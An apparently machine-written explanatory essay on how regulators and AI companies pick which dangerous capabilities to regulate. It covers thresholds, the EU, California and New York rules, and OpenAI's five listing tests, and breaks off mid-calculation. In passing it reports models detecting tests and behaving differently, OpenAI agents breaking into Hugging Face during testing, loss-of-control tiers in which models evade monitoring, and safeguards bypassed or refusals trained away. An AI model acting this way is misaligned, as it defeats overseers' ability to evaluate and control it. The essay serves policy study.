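# Choosing which dangerous AI capabilities to regulate, and the ethical disagreements behind the choice

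## What a dangerous capability is and why regulators must choose

A dangerous capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is something the system can do, or can help a person do, that could cause serious harm. Common examples are helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and manipulating people on a large scale. The term mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable yet developed. After one company trains such a model, millions of people may use it for purposes nobody specified in advance. Governments and AI companies now attach duties and safety measures to some dangerous capabilities, but they cannot give every capability equal attention, so they have to decide which to address first.

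Until recently, discussion of dangerous AI capabilities was largely forecasting. When Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*, they judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Three years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that several developers, based on their own tests, can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

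### From capability to harm

People arguing about AI risk often confuse what a model can do, what it tends to do, what people do with it, and what damage results. To see the difference, suppose a model can read a program's source code and find security flaws in it.

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. For example, a model given the code of a records system that many hospitals run could find a flaw unknown to the system's maker and write a short program that exploits it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates hazards of competence, where a model succeeds at something people do not want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. A model that misreads the code and declares a vulnerable system secure can also hurt patients, but that is a malfunction that better flaw-finding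 would fix. However, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts system failure among the ways dangerous capabilities may cause mass harm, along with malicious people and misaligned systems (systems whose goals diverge from what people intend).

Propensity is how often, and in what circumstances, a model does what it is capable of doing. One model might refuse to write an exploit, while another that is stuck on an unrelated task might look for security flaws without being asked. Propensity matters most when the system acts on its own. When a criminal directs it, the criminal supplies the intent, and the relevant propensity is the model's readiness to comply. Refusal has so far been a weak barrier. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Anyone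 can download the internal parameters of an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing. Regulators therefore have good reason to consider a model's capabilities even if it usually refuses harmful requests.

A use is a capability applied in a particular setting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, divides a use into five parts: the domain, the purpose, the capability, the user and the subject, meaning the person whom the system affects. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to attack its network with an AI model and report the weak points. The domain is healthcare, the purpose is repair and the user is the firm. If an extortion gang runs the same model on the same code, the capability is the same but the user and purpose are different. Such capabilities are called dual-use because they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anderljung and colleagues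 thought that automated flaw-finding could eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, though that figure alone does not show which side gained.

Harm is the damage itself, such as locked patient records, cancelled operations, or perhaps a death. The gang's use of the model does not guarantee harm, since the hospital may have patched the flaw or kept good backups. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and assesses risk by the probability and severity of that hazard becoming real. An unpatched flaw that a capable model could exploit is a hazard. Assessing the risk requires estimating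 how likely the attack is and how bad it would be.

An AI system can cause harm without having any spectacular capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a narrow capability can matter a great deal when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities can be effective when combined in the right workflow. Low scores on separate tests of each ability are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

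### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Rules need a trigger, a point at which extra duties begin. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of trigger by what they measure.

A compute threshold selects models by the number of calculations used to train them. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. The main advantage of this measure is that developers can forecast it before training starts. But it is a rather weak indicator of danger, and better data or algorithms can produce a strong model with less computation. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to find the models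 that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safety measures are required. For the flaw-finding model, the threshold might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without expert help. Evaluators look for such abilities with standard test sets, expert probing and uplift studies. Uplift is how much a system improves a person's performance beyond what other tools allow. In the uplift studies described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some people attempt a task with the AI model, and researchers compare their results with a baseline such as internet access alone.

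A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have used such thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In the AI version that Koessler and colleagues sketch, the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

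In principle a risk threshold is the right one to use, because risk is what people actually want to limit. Capability is a proxy for it, and a little arithmetic shows how loose the proxy can be. For attacks by criminals, very roughly:

extra harm per year = attempts with access to the model × rise in the success rate × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, criminals make 200 attempts a year on hospital networks, and a new model would raise their success rate from 10% to 13%. If every attacker can use the model, there are six extra break-ins a year (200 × 0.03). If the developer vets its customers so that only 20 of those attempts involve the model, the figure falls to 0.6. If everyone has access but hospitals patch quickly, so that the success rate rises by only one percentage point, there are two extra break-ins. The model's capability is the same in all three cases, but the risk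 differs by up to a factor of ten.

Capability became the usual trigger mainly because the other factors that determine risk are hard to know. A laboratory can test a model before release, but it cannot count the criminals who will want the model or say how fast hospitals will patch their systems. AI risk estimates also lack anything like the long records of failures that aircraft engineers work from. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then building risk models, which trace the paths from a capability to a harm, to work out the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions are based mostly on it.

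At the time, companies did only part of this. They asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but mostly did not consider how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. A second weakness, more relevant to a regulator choosing between capabilities, is that without risk estimates, the thresholds for cyberattack and biological assistance may unintentionally permit quite different amounts of expected harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also calls for assessment to move from capabilities alone to models that connect capability and deployment context to the resulting harm. However, the *2026 Singapore Consensus* still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as a research task, and for now regulators are using capability as a proxy for risk.

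### Why a regulator cannot cover everything

An agency cannot simply test every model for every dangerous capability and restrict whatever it finds, first because testing is difficult. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Testing for each capability therefore takes repeated, skilled work, often by specialists who are in short supply. A serious test of virology assistance needs virologists, and one of finding security flaws needs experts whom banks and hospitals are also trying to hire.

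Restrictions that block harmful uses of a capability will usually block some beneficial ones too. A model that helps chemists develop medicines may help someone else develop a toxin. Anderljung and colleagues recount how researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it returned over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the previous year's edition of the research agenda, notes that some biology laboratory protocols serve harmless and harmful experiments equally well. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, argues that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what, specifically, to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the very risks in question. This seems to be the decisive objection to choosing what to restrict by applying precaution across the board.

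Specialists in AI governance also complain that definitions of dual-use capabilities are too vague to work with. The term "dual-use" itself has two meanings, since export-control law applies it to goods with both civilian and military applications. A company that cannot tell what counts may report everything and overwhelm the agency, or it may report very little. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that it was unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" lay and that their own definition was too imprecise for regulatory purposes.

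Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, is more optimistic about part of this. He assesses legal definitions against six requirements and finds that definitions by capability can be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. But he finds that they cover both too much and too little. A rule about the ability to manipulate physical objects would catch both industrial robots and vending machines, though their risks are very different. It would also miss some risks, because a capability on its own never accounts for the whole risk. His verdict on precision, however, depends a good deal on examples like this one, where a machine either has the ability or does not. Helping someone towards a weapon is a matter of degree, so the drafter has to say how much help is too much.

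Lists of dangerous capabilities also tend to grow. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples: biological and chemical weapons, persuasive disinformation, offensive cyber operations and evasion of human control. The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 named cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* added radiological knowledge and deception. Each addition is defensible. General-purpose systems keep turning out to have new abilities, and an official who removes an item risks being blamed if something then goes wrong. But evaluators don't get more time as the list grows, so a longer list may mean only that each item is checked less thoroughly.

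Some bodies have instead narrowed the range of risks they cover. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explained that careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies were looking at the rest. In narrowing the report, they still had to choose whose problems would get the attention of more than 100 experts.

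Some people reject the choice itself. An essay in Lawfare, published about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, called the premise of the debate over which AI harms to target and which to ignore "questionable", and warned that the quarrel was undermining calls for any robust governance. This is a fair point about politics, since people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones can support many of the same laws. But an agency with one team of evaluators and three models to examine in a week still has to choose which harms to test for first, and it can do so without calling the others unimportant.

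### The prioritisation problem

The prioritisation problem is how regulators should decide which dangerous capabilities to address first, given their limited attention. It raises both factual and ethical questions, which need different kinds of answer.

Three of the questions are mainly factual: how likely a capability is to lead to harm, how severe the harm would be (in deaths, injuries, money or people affected), and how far regulation could prevent it. The last is easy to neglect. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse imagery as comparatively mature, with standards and adoption as the main bottleneck, whereas methods that durably remove dangerous biological knowledge from open-weight models are still a research goal. An hour of an official's time may therefore provide more protection in one area than in the other, regardless of which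 harm is worse. Experts disagree about all three questions, but better evidence could in principle narrow the disagreement.

Evidence will not settle the remaining questions. Regulators must decide whether to count only deaths and destruction as harms, or also lost privacy, humiliation and a slow weakening of democratic life. They must also decide how to compare unlike harms, and what level of risk is acceptable in exchange for what benefits. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that in the past year 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit fakes. It also states that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". People who accepted both statements, and agreed on the exact probability and death toll of the attack, could still disagree about which capability to regulate first.

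*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) uses the term normative ambiguity for disagreement over which values, priorities and boundaries belong in a risk appraisal. This disagreement leaves the parties without clear criteria for judging the appraisal's result. The ambiguity is easy to miss because a finished threshold looks like a technical specification. Koessler and colleagues observe that a criterion for acceptable risk can reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, based on utility, fairness or rights, and that the people who choose the criterion rarely state that viewpoint. For instance, a numerical limit on expected deaths tends to favour general welfare over individual liberties, and an engineer can apply the limit without noticing this.

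## Which capabilities current rules single out, and by what tests

Legislators and AI companies have already chosen which dangerous capabilities to prioritise. The European Union, California and New York each list dangers that developers of frontier models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their own lists to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. Biological weapons are on all of these lists and cyberattack is on nearly all, but the lists differ a lot in how much harm has to be at stake, and several capabilities appear on only some of them.

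### The lists side by side

The lists differ in legal force. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can show that it meets the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended the act in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely.

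Company frameworks are promises that the companies can rewrite, but under California's SB 53 a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risks the company considers most serious and what it will do about them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet that law and the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer one applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

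Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains to spot less extreme risks sooner.

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

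| List | Capabilities covered | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN attack; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights | No figure. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society |
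| California SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human; evading the control of developer or user | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Substantially California's list | California's figures |
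| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident |
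| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage by the model; automated research | Catastrophic harm, with no single figure |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) | CBRN; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; acceleration of AI research; misalignment | Severe harm, with no figure |

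The most striking gap is between OpenAI's own two documents. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be well over the limit in the governance framework and far short of the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defends the higher bar on the ground that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and points out that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. (Pairing deaths with dollars also implies a value for a life, which the drafters leave unstated.)

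The lower harm figure doesn't seem to bring in models at a lower level of ability. The governance framework sorts models into three tiers for every danger except manipulation. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 begins where a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release at the same point, in the same words. The top tiers for biology and cyberattack also repeat the older document. So the harm figure for deaths fell at least twentyfold between the two documents while the capability thresholds hardly changed. The same thresholds might suit both figures if a model that can help a novice kill 50 people can also help him kill thousands, but OpenAI does not make that argument. Without it, the harm figure does little to determine when safeguards are due.

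OpenAI's legal figure is also slightly narrower than California's. OpenAI mentions only deaths, while California counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that maimed 60 people and killed nobody would qualify under California's definition. The difference may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example of severe harm and says it means to cover everything in that definition.

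Entries that share a name can also cover different things. Suppose an extortion gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence includes making attacks much easier for malicious people, such as this gang. The cyberattack clause in California's SB 53 applies only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the gang directs the model step by step, the clause doesn't cover the attack, however many patients die. SB 53's weapons clause has no such condition, since it covers expert-level help to a person.

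### OpenAI's five tests

Most of these lists don't give a reason for each entry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an exception. Since April 2025, it has included explicit tests that a capability must pass to be listed.

OpenAI's first list, published in December 2023, was more of a working judgement. It covered cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, which OpenAI (2023) described as the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross. The 2025 version replaced this judgement with five criteria, which OpenAI says were influenced by a framework from Meta. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI then measures that capability at every major release and prepares safeguards in advance.

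Under the new tests, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new group called Research Categories, for which it develops evaluations and studies how harm might come about but does not yet set formal thresholds. It also split model autonomy into parts and kept only one, self-improvement, as a Tracked Category.

A danger counts as plausible only if there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This excludes fears with no mechanism behind them, such as the idea that a very clever system might somehow do something terrible. Unprecedented harms can still qualify, and OpenAI accepts that it may need strong safeguards against them. The pathway must also be understood in enough detail. OpenAI placed autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, in the Research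 Categories because it judged its account of the threat too immature.

The measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests how much a model helps at five stages, from the first idea through obtaining materials to release. The criterion excludes capabilities that may well be dangerous but that nobody can yet test properly. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because the expertise needed to build a working device is classified and a company cannot fully study the risk on its own. OpenAI also mentions physical barriers such as access to fissile material, which affect how likely the harm is rather than how well the risk can be measured.

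Being unable to measure a danger is an odd reason for leaving it off a list, since the danger is just as large either way. The reason makes sense for a company, because a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger anything. But a government has access to classified information and can pay for new tests to be developed, so a regulator that adopted the criterion unchanged would be restricting itself for a reason that applies mainly to companies.

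A risk is severe if it could cause the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition excludes most of the harm AI systems do now. A fraud that empties one pensioner's account does not qualify, nor does a fake sexual image that drives one child to suicide. Large numbers of small harms are harder to classify. Unlike California's definition, this one does not specify that the harm must come from a single incident, so ten million frauds of $20,000 each would total $200 billion and arguably qualify. Other harms would not qualify however many people suffered them. Someone who loses a job because of a biased system, or who stops attending protests because cameras recognise her, has not suffered grave injury or, perhaps, much economic damage.

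An outcome meets the net-new test if it was impossible to achieve with existing tools and resources without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests using the tools and resources of 2021 as the baseline. A model that recites a poison recipe from an old chemistry textbook doesn't meet the test. An outcome also counts as new if it was previously impossible at that scale, for that kind of attacker, or at that cost. For example, an old type of cyberattack counts as new if it used to take a skilled team and one teenager can now carry it out with frontier AI.

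A 2021 baseline excludes the help that people now get from chatbots in general, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Fixing the baseline also keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice with the tools of 2021 had a 2% chance of making a certain toxin, and that four successive models raised this to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each model adds only two percentage points over its predecessor, so a company that compared them this way could approve all four as minor updates. Yet the last model adds eight points to the 2021 figure, making success five times as likely.

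For self-improvement, OpenAI compares a model's contribution with how its researchers worked in 2024, not 2021. OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would still track the danger.

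California's SB 53 has its own net-new test, which excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The test has no baseline year, so if somebody posts a dangerous protocol on a website tomorrow, a model that repeats it creates no catastrophic risk as the law defines it. OpenAI's version would still count the risk if the protocol was not available in 2021.

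The last criterion is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure could put it right. This excludes damage that builds up slowly enough for society to notice and correct it. The harm from a discriminatory lending model might be excluded, for example, since a court can order the bank to stop and to compensate the applicants. A slow harm still qualifies if it cannot be undone, but whether that is true of a gradual loss of trust in elections is an open question.

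The tests leave considerable room for judgement, as the treatment of self-improvement shows. OpenAI calls its risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and describes the danger as a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities with severe consequences that are hard to predict. Consequences that are hard to predict do not easily meet the requirement for an identifiable pathway to harm, and autonomous replication failed for much the same reason. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently, and OpenAI mentions that it measures them with different evaluations. Still, the company seems to have thought self-improvement too important to leave out and then interpreted the criteria generously.

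Once a capability is on the list, OpenAI sets two thresholds for it. High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. Critical capability creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. In cyberattack, a model is High if it can automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. In 2023, OpenAI's Critical threshold required that ability "across all software projects". Few models would ever have met that, so the 2025 wording probably lowered the threshold.

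### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise these rules. That summer, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. An unreleased model called Astra also looked as though it might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and that it needed an approach extending beyond the current one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewriting was already under way and that much of the document dated from 2023.

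OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026, so that framework's five tests seem to be still in use. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra under the existing framework as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. Its newsroom page, *Safety*, lists a revised Model Spec and several other items between 7 October and 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework.

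OpenAI now does more than its 2025 rules require. Those rules call for safeguards during development mainly when a model reaches the Critical level. Since August, the company has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. The requirement depends on a model's general strength and what the model is doing, and applies whether or not anyone has found a particular dangerous capability.

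On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further in the same direction. It proposed that all developers adopt shared thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Such a rule would not single out biology, cyberattack or any other capability. It would work more like a compute threshold, but would be based on the finished model's performance rather than the computing used to train it. If other companies and governments adopted the proposal, lists of dangerous capabilities would matter less for deciding when rules apply and more for deciding what to look for once a model reaches a threshold.

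### What the government institutes look for

Britain and the United States both have public bodies that test frontier models. Neither body is a regulator or can block a release, but the tests they choose influence which dangers there is good evidence for. Both governments narrowed the bodies' remits in 2025.

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine a wide range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the remote possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office,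 the UK's interior ministry.

The new remit follows the familiar boundary between policing and equality law at least as much as it follows the scale of harm. It covers fraud and child abuse, which kill few people directly and would not easily meet OpenAI's test of severity. Like bioterrorism, both involve a criminal. Bias usually does not, because a company can build a discriminatory system without anybody intending harm.

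In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's tasks had included standards for authenticating AI-generated content. The new centre was to lead evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

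"Demonstrable" resembles OpenAI's measurability test and likewise favours dangers that testers already know how to test for. But the word is vaguer, since it could mean that a laboratory can demonstrate the capability or that somebody has demonstrated an actual harm. Novel biological weapons would qualify only on the first reading, because no one is known to have made one with AI. Biased hiring systems have a stronger case on the second, because there is evidence of actual discrimination. As the centre's list includes biosecurity but not discrimination, the department must have meant something like the first reading, and must also have already decided that the centre should deal with national security.

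### Where the lists agree and where they part

Agreement is strongest on biological and chemical weapons. Every list in the table covers them, as do the remits of both institutes. They also clearly meet all five of OpenAI's tests, perhaps because the tests were written with these weapons in mind. OpenAI builds safeguards against both but puts biological evaluations first, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

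Cyberattack is singled out almost as often. The exception is Anthropic, whose February 2026 policy set no separate threshold for it, although the company tests its models for it. Regulators and companies agree less on what makes a cyberattack catastrophic. California's legislators were thinking of a model that attacks on its own, while the EU's drafters also had human attackers in mind. OpenAI's thresholds cover both.

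Loss of control is on most of the lists in some form, but its thresholds are still rough. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. At Tier 2, a model can do an expert's sustained work and reliably escape detection across many kinds of test. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had already sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

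Laws and company frameworks commonly list nuclear weapons as a risk, but differ in how they treat them in practice. California, the EU and Google DeepMind include them under CBRN. OpenAI's governance framework does too, but OpenAI says there that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and none of its CBRN tiers mentions a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's current thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons. Counting the frameworks that list nuclear weapons would therefore overstate how much nuclear testing is done. The companies may be right that fissile material is a bigger obstacle than knowledge, in which case the missing tests matter little.

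All three companies have thresholds for self-improvement, but SB 53 does not. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level is fully automated research. OpenAI would also infer that a model had reached it if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months. At Google DeepMind, Flynn and colleagues describe models that could speed up AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels", and require a safety review even for large-scale internal use. SB 53's definition starts with people killed or injured in a single incident. That is probably why it omits self-improvement, since faster research injures nobody by itself, however much danger it may lead to later.

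Manipulation is the most contested item. The EU Code requires companies to assess it, but California's law does not mention it. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated persuasion on a scale from the effect of a low-quality article to the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It dropped the category in 2025 because it judged that persuasion did not meet its new criteria. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had reached "medium" on the scale, meaning they were about as persuasive as typical human writing. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation five months later. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

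OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers manipulation again, presumably because the EU Code requires it. The other dangers have three levels with examples, but for manipulation OpenAI writes only that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Much of the company's policy on manipulation is in other documents, including the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the October 2026 version has human agency as one of its five core values. That may well protect users, but it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

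None of the lists names discrimination as a capability. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. That requirement was a compromise after a dispute among the Code's drafters. The EU mostly deals with discrimination elsewhere in the AI Act, through duties on particular uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

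Surveillance is missing too, which is more surprising because it meets several of OpenAI's tests. A government could plausibly have a model read every citizen's messages and pick out the dissidents, and testers could measure how accurately the model does it. The outcome is net new in cost and scale, since no secret police has ever had enough officers to read everything. It may even be irremediable, if the government uses what it learns to make itself impossible to remove. Surveillance is left out because OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers physical harm and economic damage but not lost freedom. SB 53 has a similar gap, and it also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government.

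## The case for putting mass-casualty capabilities first

Capabilities that could help kill a great many people feature prominently in most current lists, and OpenAI's severity test starts at thousands of deaths. People who defend this order argue that some harms are too large or too hard to undo for courts and compensation to repair. They conclude that regulators must act before a company releases a dangerous model, but only for a few capabilities, because acting early is burdensome. Supporters disagree about why mass death deserves priority, and their different reasons lead to different lists. Some consider only the people now alive, some include everyone who might live in the future, and some appeal to a duty not to risk irreversible losses.

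### Why remedies after the event come too late

Much safety law works after the fact. If a faulty boiler explodes, the injured sue, the maker pays, and other makers take more care. But suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to make a pathogen that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, a little less than US agencies use, the damages would be $10 trillion, which the developer could not pay. If $100 billion in damages would already bankrupt the developer, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more financial reason to prevent $10 trillion in harm than to prevent $100 billion.

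Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for early action that are specific to frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, the safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. If a regulator waits for the first attack, the model may already be on thousands of computers that the regulator cannot reach. Thieves can also take a model before release, so Anderljung and colleagues consider licences for development as well as deployment. They note that the United States already requires permission to test experimental aircraft and registration to hold certain dangerous pathogens.

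Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Bengio and colleagues would also keep liability as an extra incentive. They argue that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. That is plausible for a pandemic, but they do not estimate the harm from either mistake. Anderljung and colleagues warn that premature rules could reflect a poor understanding of the technology, become hard to change, and even hold back safety research.

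This burden is the main argument for a short list. Anderljung and colleagues think that only the highest-risk activities justify a licence, and only where other approaches seem inadequate. A short list also lets testers examine each danger more thoroughly and makes it easier for a developer to tell whether it has complied. However, the first of their three reasons is an argument against a short list, because if dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly, some will be ones that nobody thought to include. A short list of capabilities that require a licence therefore makes sense only if somebody also looks for dangers outside it.

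### The argument from people now alive

Before a US agency issues a major safety rule, it usually compares the rule's cost with what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this standard method to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people.

They start with the size of the risk, taking most of their figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimates a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, in the next century. Over the same period, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 3% and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give about a 17% chance of catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. On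 these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. On deliberately cautious assumptions, the benefit is:

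330 million Americans × 0.055% = 181,500 lives saved on average

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

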